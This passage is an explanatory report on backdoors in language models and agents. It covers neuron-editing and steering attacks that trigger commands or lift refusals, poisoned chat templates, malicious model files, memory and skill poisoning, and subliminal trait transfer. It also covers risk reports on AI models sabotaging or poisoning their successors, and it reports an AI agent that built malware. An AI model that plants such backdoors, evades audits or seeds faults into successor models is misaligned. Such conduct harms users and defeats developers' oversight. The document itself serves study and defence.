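Here the activation a_n(h) is a single number that measures how strongly neuron n responds to h. The vector w_n is the neuron's fixed output, which the model multiplies by the activation and adds to the total. Because the total is a sum, someone can rewrite one neuron without changing the layer's other terms. If the rewritten neuron's activation stays near zero on ordinary inputs, its output has almost no effect on the model's response to them.

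Zeng and colleagues call a neuron dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Such neurons are plentiful. The researchers simultaneously switched off 128 of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a small NVIDIA model for command-line work. The predictions changed by less than 0.001 on average in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By a standard inequality, when the mean divergence is κ, at most √(κ/2) of the probability shifts on average, or about 2% here.

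Their attack, Lazarus, uses these spare neurons. Each edited neuron responds strongly only when the trigger is in the context, and its new output makes one particular token the most likely next token. A payload of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons. They fire in order because each one also responds to the part of the payload that the model has already written. The attack edits the last layer, where the state already reflects the whole context. A linear classifier could often detect the trigger from the state at that point, and an edited neuron has to make much the same distinction.

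A few tokens are enough to cause serious harm, because a short command can fetch and run a longer script. The table gives results for a trigger that appears while the agent is working.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
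| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

On Nemotron, 23 examples also gave a success rate of at least 98.8% when the trigger was in the user's request. The attack also worked on a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Zeng and colleagues saw no false triggers on any of the models. They ran 2,169 tests without the trigger on Nemotron, so its true rate of false triggers could still be as high as 0.14%, or about one run in 720.

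Most of these rates come from logs of earlier agent runs. The researchers gave the edited model a log up to the trigger and checked whether it predicted every token of the payload, supplying the correct earlier tokens at each step. A working agent continues from its own output, usually with some randomness, and one wrong token can spoil a command. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tests with agents acting freely would help show whether the results hold for complete attacks. The payload in the main tests was also harmless, a command that prints a marker.

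The attacker also has to know something about the harness, because a command does nothing unless it is in a format the harness accepts. To get around this, the researchers fitted one edit to Qwen3.6-27B using 15 formats. The edited model produced the correct action in 74.8% of triggered runs in one harness and 26.2% in another, both with formats among the 15. In a third harness, whose format was not among them, the rate was 40%. Running the model in an unusual harness may therefore break the attack, but a recipient can't rely on that.

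Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the edit. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the clean Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks (46.6%) and two edited versions each completed 37 (42.1%), with one attempt per task. Two runs of the same clean model could easily differ by as much. On the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the clean model solved 65.8% and the edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%.

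Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea in February 2026 while running the model Opus 4.5. They told security teams inside and outside Microsoft, then spent months developing the method and defences against it before publishing in November. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. An attacker would need write access to the weights, which they could get through a stolen account or a compromised pipeline or storage system.

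The most reliable check is to compare the weights with the originals. Fine-tuning and quantization make small changes to most of the weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few vectors. When the original weights weren't available, purpose-built detectors still caught most of the edited checkpoints.

### Steering edits and cheap automated ones

Whereas Lazarus makes a model write a fixed command, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, edited weights so that a trigger switches off a model's refusals. They started from activation steering, in which researchers find the direction in a model's internal activity that separates answering from refusing and push the activity along it. They then wrote that push into the weights so that it has almost no effect without the trigger. The method aims for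 ΔK₀ = 0, where Δ is the change to the weights and K₀ is the activity recorded on prompts without the trigger, and achieves this approximately. The edited Llama-2-7b-chat gave harmful answers to 60.0% of one set of dangerous requests with the trigger and 1.0% without it. On another set the figures were 85.4% and 30.1%, and the unedited model scored 28.7% without the trigger. A recipient who measured only how often the model refuses would therefore notice little wrong. With an older editing method, JailbreakEdit, the model agreed to answer and then backed out on 42.6% of the first set, compared with 13.6% for the steering edit.

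Edits like these used to need an expert to choose the layer and work out the change. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the job to an inexpensive language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, along with a written description of the backdoor, several hundred labelled reviews, and tools for probing and changing a model's weights. It succeeded in all 18 sessions, on three models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, at an average cost of $1.74 and 16.5 minutes. With the trigger present, the edited models labelled positive reviews as negative 99.2% of the time. One edit changed a single neuron, or 6,144 weights out of 1.24 billion. However, all the models were small, and the backdoor only had to produce a one-word label, which is far easier than producing a working command. Edits fitted on business reviews also often misfired on film reviews containing something close to the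 trigger, where errors rose by around 9 to 10 percentage points. Testers are therefore more likely to find such a backdoor if they try near misses than if they wait for the exact trigger to appear.

### The parts around the weights

Inspecting the base model's weights will not reveal a fault stored in another part of the delivery, so each part needs its own check.

| Part | What the attacker changes | When the change acts | Would inspecting the weights reveal it? | Ordinary check |
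|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | The model file itself, or scripts supplied with it | As soon as the recipient loads the model | No | Refuse formats and settings that let a model run code; scan for malware |
| Chat template | The text that reaches the model | At every call, or only when a trigger phrase appears | No | Compare it with the developer's official template |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | When the adapter is switched on and the trigger appears | Only if the inspector examines the adapter too | Run the same tests with and without it |
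| Full-precision weights that change behaviour once compressed | Values that rounding will alter | After the recipient compresses the model | Probably not, before compression | Test the compressed copy |
| Compiler or inference code | The calculation from input to output | While the model runs | No | Reinstall from a trusted source; compare outputs with a second program |
| Stored memory | Notes and documents that the agent retrieves | When a task brings up the altered record | No | Trace records to their origin; repeat the task with empty memory |
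| Skill or plugin | Instructions or code that extend the agent | When the agent loads or uses it | No | Read it and whatever it installs; log what it runs |

Comparing outputs works well for changes that act all the time. If a change has a rare trigger, the comparison will probably miss it, like any other test on ordinary prompts, because those prompts rarely include the trigger. Examining the component itself is usually the stronger check in that case.

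### Files that run code when they load

Many older model files use pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading the data, so opening a model can run a program. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a header that describes them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, notes that the safetensors loader also rejects a file if the weights listed in its header do not exactly fill the rest of the file, so a file with a hidden program appended will not load. GGUF loaders have no such rule and ignore anything after the last weight.

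Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model's page on Hugging Face can also include Python scripts that define how to build the model, and a loading option lets the recipient's computer run them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays a case that the security company JFrog reported. On 24 November 2026, a new account published what looked like a tuned version of a small Llama model but was a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran before the computer read any weights, so the format of the weights made no difference.

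The attacker in that case was an AI agent, or someone using one. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the uploading machine and published the agent's own access key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, posted a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

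Such a program can also stay dormant while analysts examine it. Claw Times describes a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, investigated by the security company HiddenLayer, whose malware checked for virtual machines, sandboxes and debuggers. Analysts use these tools to run suspect files safely, so malware that stays inactive when it detects them behaves like a backdoor triggered by the absence of a test. The repository had 244,000 recorded downloads, but HiddenLayer thought that figure might be inflated, and most of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the page appeared to be automatically generated. A model's popularity is therefore not a reliable sign that others have checked it.

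Malware scanning can catch faults of this kind, and Microsoft offers it for high-visibility models on its Foundry platform.

### Chat templates

A backdoor in a chat template is a few lines of readable text, unlike one in the weights. If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the altered template puts hidden instructions ahead of everything else the model receives. Otherwise it produces exactly the same prompt as the clean template, so no test without the trigger can distinguish the two templates.

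The model needs no special training to carry out the payload because it follows the hidden instructions. In their study, first released in February 2026, Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 500 questions for each model and condition. One payload was an instruction to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template and the trigger were both present, and changed by less than two percentage points when only one of them was. The wrong answers read smoothly. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a triggered model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

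Another payload instructed the model to include a web address controlled by the attacker. The model did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible and 81% when it was hidden in a comment. The team repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. Success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. Changing the engine does not prevent the attack, because every engine runs the template before the model receives any input.

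The attack also worked on agents, but its success varied by model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the payload succeeded in 69% of triggered cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most cases where the payload failed with Qwen3-8B, the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, rather than refusing. One defence cut the payload's success rate with Mistral-8B on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks. In a small demonstration with a real coding agent, the template made the agent add a malicious script to a web application in all five triggered trials and in none of the five trials without the trigger.

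Attackers can also use templates to attack the computer directly. A flaw discovered in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF files, allowed a template to execute arbitrary code. A software update fixed the flaw, but it does not stop hidden instructions, because they use only the normal features of the template language.

When Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, its security scans did not flag them. They recommend comparing a downloaded template with the one the original developer published. This check is easy to run and would expose the added lines, but companies often customise their templates for legitimate reasons, so someone has to read the differences. Scanning for suspicious patterns avoids some of that work, but an attacker can evade the scanner by disguising the trigger condition.

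### A poisoned template in use

By November 2026, criminals were using the method. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

One account published three copies of a small model advertised as free of safety restrictions. When a user's message contained two words that begin many questions, their chat template instructed the model to download and run a script. Almost any acceptance test would include those words. But the model can run the script only as an agent with access to a command line, so a tester using an ordinary chat window might see only an odd reply.

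The other account, Mir2k, prepared its attack in two stages. It first uploaded two models with clean chat templates and a Windows remote-control program appended after the weights, where no loader would read it. On 26 November it replaced the templates with ones that made the models begin every reply with a command for the user to run. The command extracted and started the hidden program. A recipient who had read the template before that date would have found nothing wrong, and would have needed to check the update too. Comparing the file's size with the point where its last weight ended would have exposed the extra data from the start.

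ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. It also reports that loading the files did nothing by itself. The user had to paste in the command or have given an agent permission to run commands. A recipient can avoid relying on the bundled template by loading a reviewed one instead.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, puts the total at 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models two days later. These figures don't measure how many people downloaded the models or how many computers were infected. Düzgün uses the word "victims" in the title of his post but gives no count of infections.

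### Adapters and compressed copies

The usual kind of adapter replaces a table of weights W in the base model with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter with a typical inner width of 8 contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

An adapter is small, but it can be large enough to hold a backdoor. In 17 of the 18 sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the changes had the same mathematical form as an adapter. In principle, a backdoor like theirs could therefore reach a recipient as an adapter while the base weights still matched the developer's original exactly, and verifying the base model would not reveal it. Two adapters loaded together could also have an effect that neither has alone, so a recipient should test the combination it plans to use. The recipient can remove an adapter only while it remains separate. Once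 someone has merged it into the weights, the recipient needs a clean copy of the base model.

Compression can introduce a fault that the full-precision model does not show. Quantization, a form of compression, rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models can therefore become the same compressed model, even if they behave differently. An attacker can look for a full-precision model that behaves well but misbehaves once compressed. Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2024 with language models, using harmful behaviors such as generating insecure code.

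The recipient could test the full-precision model thoroughly, then create the fault by compressing it with software that has not been tampered with. Compression works as part of the trigger, much as the learned border did in BadBone. The recipient can check for this by running acceptance tests on the exact copy that will go into use and investigating any difference from the full-precision version's behaviour that is larger than rounding usually explains.

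This trick mainly threatens recipients who compress models themselves. A volunteer who publishes ready-made GGUF files doesn't need it, because they can put an ordinary backdoor in the compressed weights. Matsuoka lists adapters, merged models and quantized copies among the ways someone other than the original developer could distribute a backdoor.

### Compilers and inference code

Before a model runs, a compiler often converts its calculations into instructions for a particular chip. The inference code then loads the result and feeds in the input. Both have full control over the output. A compromised version of either could detect a trigger and change the output, even though the weights on disk would be identical to the developer's.

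ImpNet, an attack built by Clifford and colleagues at Cambridge and elsewhere, inserts a backdoor while the compiler is converting the model, so neither the training data nor the original weights contain any trace of it. Even a compiler that has not been tampered with reorders some calculations, which changes the rounding, so the results differ slightly from those of the uncompiled model. These differences are normally harmless, but a recipient who compares two inference programs has to allow for them, which makes a subtle alteration harder to spot.

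Criminals have so far used these programs to get into computers rather than to control models. In December 2022, someone published a malicious package under the name of a compiler used by PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks. Computers that installed PyTorch's test version during the week the malicious package was available received it, and it collected files and system information and sent them to an outside server. The usual software precautions apply, such as pinning exact versions and verifying where each package came from.

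### Memory, skills and plugins

An agent can acquire a dormant fault through its stored memory after delivery, even if its model is unmodified. Matsuoka distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent follows them during that session. Instructions saved in memory persist, and the harness supplies them again whenever it retrieves the record. An agent usually retrieves records that resemble its current task, so a task on a particular topic can trigger the instructions. Deleting the malicious email or web page does not delete what the agent saved from it.

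Experiments have shown that poisoned memory and document stores can work this way. No cases are known outside experiments, but some could have gone unnoticed, because memory is private to each organisation and outside researchers cannot scan it as Düzgün scanned Hugging Face.

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. People often share skills publicly. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*, the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills on ClawHub, a catalogue for the open-source agent OpenClaw. They came from only 13 developer accounts.

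Securitricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes how the malicious skills worked. Some contained hidden instructions that caused the agent to carry out harmful actions for the user. Others looked like legitimate tools but told the user to run disguised commands or install additional software, which was malware for stealing data or mining cryptocurrency. Many of these skills were closer to ordinary malware than to a backdoor with a rare trigger, because they did their harm soon after installation. However, a skill could also be written to delay its harm. Because a skill's instructions are plain text, reading them is a practical check, provided that the reader also checks everything the skill downloads.

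### What has turned up in public

Malicious loading code, poisoned chat templates and malicious skills have appeared on public sites, apparently for criminal purposes. Compromised software packages have too, although the PyTorch package stole data and did not alter models. Research has demonstrated backdoors that change a model's behaviour through adapters, compression and compilers, but there seems to be no documented criminal use of them up to December 2026.

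Researchers have uploaded edited weights to a public hub at least once. According to Zeng and colleagues, in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

One reason for the pattern is probably that stealing passwords with a script takes less skill than altering neurons, though Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this difference is shrinking. The other reason is that investigators are more likely to find changes that are easy to search for. A chat template is a short text, and ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün's scan read 572,184 of them. A comparable search of the weights would mean examining billions of numbers per model, often without an original to compare them with. Even for templates, five is a minimum, since the scan could have missed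 a well-disguised condition.

A break-in at a model hub could do more damage than fake accounts, because the attacker might alter models that people already trust. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and stole internal credentials. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company had seen no evidence that the attacker tampered with public models, datasets or its wider software supply chain. Recipients who had recorded the hashes of their files (short fingerprints that change if the file does) before July could easily check for tampering, but others have to rely on the company's investigation.

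## Sabotage passed from one AI system to the next

A recipient may use a compromised system to build other systems. If the compromised system puts its fault into its own replacement, the fault outlasts the original. Programmers have known for decades that the same problem can occur in compilers, which turn human-readable source code into files that a machine can run.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture, describes a four-step attack on the C compiler of the Unix operating system. The compiler is written in C, so an existing version has to compile each new one.

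1. The attacker adds lines to the compiler's source code that recognise the Unix login program. When the compiler builds that program, it inserts code that accepts a second password known to the attacker. The login program's own source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source could spot the added lines.
2. The attacker adds more lines that recognise the compiler's own source. When the compiler builds a new compiler, it inserts both sets of lines.
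3. The attacker builds this altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source. The installed compiler puts them back whenever anyone uses it to build a new compiler from the clean source.

From then on the login program accepts the attacker's password, and no source code shows why. Thompson explains this persistence with a harmless example. To add a new symbol for the vertical tab character, he first had to write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source. Once he had built a compiler from that source, he could replace the number in the source with the new symbol, and every later compiler would still contain the number.

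Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. He used the compiler as an example, but the same attack could be hidden in any program that handles other programs, or in a processor's built-in microcode, where it would be harder to find.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a countermeasure that he published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 dissertation. Write C(s) for the file that compiler C produces from source code s. Let A be the suspect compiler and s its published source. In the simplest case A was built by an earlier copy of itself, so an honest A reproduces itself exactly: A(s) = A. The tester takes a second, independent compiler T and computes

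A₁ = T(s), then A₂ = A₁(s),

and compares A₂ with A bit by bit.

A₁ will not match A, because two compilers turn the same source into different machine instructions. But if A does only what s describes, as A₁ does, the two should produce identical files from the same input, so A₂ should match A. If A contains Thompson's additions, A₂ will lack them and will not match. When a different compiler built A, the tester uses that compiler's source in the first step.

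T could even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor does not act during this test. The defender can choose T after the attack, so the attacker would need to have compromised every compiler the defender might pick. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler he had deliberately corrupted.

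The method requires the compiler that built A to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. A match proves only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source to find out whether it does anything unwelcome.

### The same problem in AI development

A model's weights come from training code and data, and AI systems now help make both. They also grade a new model's answers and run the experiments used to decide how to train it.

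| Work the older model does | How a fault could reach the successor | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Writes training code | A bug or backdoor in the code | The code, line by line |
| Generates training data | A pattern in text that looks harmless | The text, though the pattern may be invisible in it |
| Grades outputs | Scores that favour some unwanted behaviour | A sample of the scores, against those of another grader |
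| Runs experiments | Results that hide a fault or favour a worse method | The results, by repeating the experiment |

Sabotage through generated training data comes closest to Thompson's attack, because the successor may be compromised even when the data people can inspect is clean. Sabotage through training code written by a model is more like his first step, before he deleted his additions from the compiler's source, because the flaw is still in the code, where a reader could find it.

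Wheeler's countermeasure is hard to apply to AI systems. Large training runs spread their arithmetic over thousands of chips, and small rounding differences usually cause two untampered runs on the same data to produce different weights. Repeating a run exactly would also cost as much as the original. Even if the weights matched perfectly, a reviewer would have to read trillions of words of training data instead of a few thousand lines of source code.

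A developer could train one successor with the suspect model's help and another with an independent model's, then compare their behaviour instead of their bits. Unlike in Wheeler's bit-by-bit comparison, a difference would have to stand out from ordinary variation between runs. If the scores of honest runs on a test have a standard deviation of σ, comparing one run with one other can only detect differences larger than about 2.8σ at the usual 95% level. With a σ of 2 percentage points, a shift of 5 points would go unnoticed. The comparison would also miss a payload with a rare trigger, because it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, whereas Wheeler's checks every bit.

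### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data generated by another model, even when the data are unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a "teacher" copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to favour a particular animal or tree and had it produce sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the remaining sequences without showing it the instruction.

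*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the student still became misaligned. The title of Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes that student's advice to a user who was tired of her husband.

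Filtering failed because it removes text whose meaning is suspect, and a list of numbers has no such meaning. The transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model. Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the student starts from weights θ, and the teacher is the same model after a small change d, so its weights are θ + d. For any set of inputs, let the matrix J hold the rates at which the model's outputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference between their outputs, the student's first small step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

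d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

which can never be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at worst sideways, and so tends to bring along the rest of what d changed. A student built on a different base model has other weights with other roles, and the argument no longer applies. The formula describes only the first step of a simplified training process, so it doesn't predict how strong the trait will become.

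### How fragile the effect is

Researchers later disagreed about whether subliminal learning would matter in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, the usual method for training adapters. Transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank (the adapter's inner width) and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

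The effect also depended heavily on context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student model on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt, 13.0% with no prompt and 0.9% with a prompt that introduced it as Qwen. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues take this as a sign of fragility, and it does make the effect an unreliable way to pass on a trait. But it also leaves the recipient with a dormant fault that the system prompt triggers. An auditor who tested the model with the Qwen prompt would have seen almost no mention of wolves, and one who used no prompt would have seen only slightly more than normal.

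In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. Adapters of different ranks need different learning rates (the size of each training step). When the researchers tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights fine-tuned.

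Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to regularization, which is anything that keeps training from fitting the data too freely. A narrow adapter is one form of it. Penalizing large changes to the weights had the same effect, and so did training on a larger number of different examples. The result for more examples matters most for big developers, who usually train all the weights but on far more data. Feng and colleagues report each result at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. Developers choose the rate that suits the task, so normal practice should produce less transfer. However, questions with one-word answers can understate the effect. Many of the student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, then put the teacher's animal into a short story.

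Transfer can also occur between models that do not share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small open models whose starting weights, training data and data order they could vary separately. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. With identical models, 97% of runs passed, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. With different starting weights and a different data order, 19% of runs passed and the median rise among them was 0.8 points, although one reached 61.1. Taking training data from an unrelated model therefore greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, at least for number sequences.

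### Ordinary answers and scores

Developers more often train models on another model's answers to questions than on number sequences. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to such answers. Google's Gemma-3 responded to general prompts after being instructed to be concise and to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed every answer that matched one of about 100 telltale patterns, or in which another model detected any favour towards the target. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers to questions about its favourite, and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%, compared with 0% for students trained on clean data. The effect varied widely between students, and Gemma-4-12B reached only 6%.

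Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences, and none reliably stopped the attack. These included having another model rewrite every answer, and telling a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what the target was. A classifier trained on the poisoned data distinguished the four targets and clean data with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. They also built a version in which the preference appeared only after a password. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but less often for the password version.

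"Subliminal" may be the wrong word for this attack. The strictest filter removed answers from the pro-British data such as a condolence beginning "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party list that included bin liners. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered data too, which people and models could often identify by reading it. A filter can miss such traces because it is easier to notice that a whole dataset leans towards Britain than to find every answer that contributes to the lean.

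The poisoned share of the data also matters here, whereas the pre-training attacks needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. An outsider would struggle to supply 40% of a developer's data, but a model that writes training data for its successor could supply nearly all of it.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a trait closer to sabotage than a preference for a politician: willingness to risk harming people to reach a goal. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on choices where an AI agent could reach its goal only by taking that risk, one to accept it and the other to avoid it. They then had both versions answer thousands of science and reasoning questions, kept only the correct answers, and trained students from three model families on them. They measured how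 often each student avoided the harmful option in new scenarios.

The table gives results for two of the students. "Divergence tokens" are the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have produced different next words.

| Student | What it learned from | Harm avoided, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
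| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers, divergence tokens excluded | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Teacher's scores only | 35.8% | 28.4% | 7.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Answers | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Answers, divergence tokens excluded | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Teacher's scores only | 42.5% | 33.4% | 9.1 |

In the rows marked "scores only", the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only rated how likely it found them, so no text passed between the two models. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had already found that general misalignment could pass this way, and more strongly than through answers written by the teacher, but their student and teacher came from the same base model. Both studies used detailed scores for each token. A grader that gives one mark per answer passes on much less information,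 so these results are weaker evidence about that kind of grading.

Transfer was weaker when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher, and one student showed almost none. The students' willingness to comply with openly harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's disposition. Rewriting the answers with another model did not remove the difference. Later training on people's preferences made the students avoid harm more often, but the one taught by the harm-accepting model still did so less often than one taught by the unmodified model. Askin and colleagues had more success with openly misaligned answers, which they could correct with almost any aligned training data or with an aligned teacher. Neither correction was tested on a trait hidden behind a rare trigger.

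The models in these experiments passed on their traits less completely than Thompson's compiler, which reproduced its additions perfectly every time. The two Qwen3-32B teachers differed by 31.4 points in how often they avoided harm. Qwen2.5-7B picked up about 88% of that difference and Granite about 75%. If every handover lost the same share, between 42% and 69% of the original difference would remain after three handovers. This is only an extrapolation, since Tang and Yen did not train a chain of models. A capable model trying to preserve a trait might also plant it afresh each time, in which case the loss would not build up.

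### Developers' sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has published assessments of whether its models might do something like this. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not consider these two general reasons sufficient on their own, so they also examined the most important routes to sabotage one by one, along with the safeguards on each.

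Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists eight routes. Two lead directly to successors:

- leaving backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models

Two others would make a faulty successor harder to catch. The model could do deliberately poor work across much of the safety research, or undermine particular projects. The remaining four are copying itself out of the company, running inside the company without authorisation, sabotaging research at other AI developers, and distorting decisions in major governments. The last two put organisations that receive the model at risk, rather than its maker.

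The same report lists limits on how complex plans and "context-dependent misalignment" can spread among its mitigations. The transfer experiments partly support this argument. They show simple preferences and dispositions passing between models, and one preference with a password, but no elaborate plan. Anthropic did not claim its tests would find everything. NDTV quotes it as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

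Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers further safeguards, including monitoring of training data and AI-assisted review of code changes. AI review is practical to apply everywhere. But if the reviewer and the model that wrote the code were both derived from the same earlier model, a fault in that model could affect both. Wheeler's independent compiler is meant to avoid this situation.

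By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's reading (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

### What outside reviewers accepted

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report with access to unredacted drafts and other material. Bowman and colleagues say that METR and an internal review team both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. The criticism led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats and to change how it trains models so that their written reasoning is easier to monitor.

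METR found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the Opus 4.6 report generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. It gave the same verdict on a revised version in March.

METR raised more specific objections to another Anthropic document, the section on automated AI research in a general risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The second objection also applies to sabotage, because a model needs to do only part of the work to influence its successor.

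In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### How much of the work AI does, and whether audits can check it

Anthropic's self-reported figures give a rough measure of exposure to this risk. In its June 2026 post "When AI builds itself", the company said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second figure. Neither figure measures how carefully people check the work, or how much of it could affect a successor's behaviour.

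Sabotage in research code is hard to find, even for auditors who are looking for it. ASMR-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Eric Gan and colleagues, contains nine machine-learning research projects and sabotaged versions of them. The sabotage changes details such as training data, settings or evaluation code so that the experiments give different results, but the method still matches its written description. The best auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77, which means it would rate a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a clean one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its first suggested repair was right in 42% of cases. People assisted by AI also struggled.

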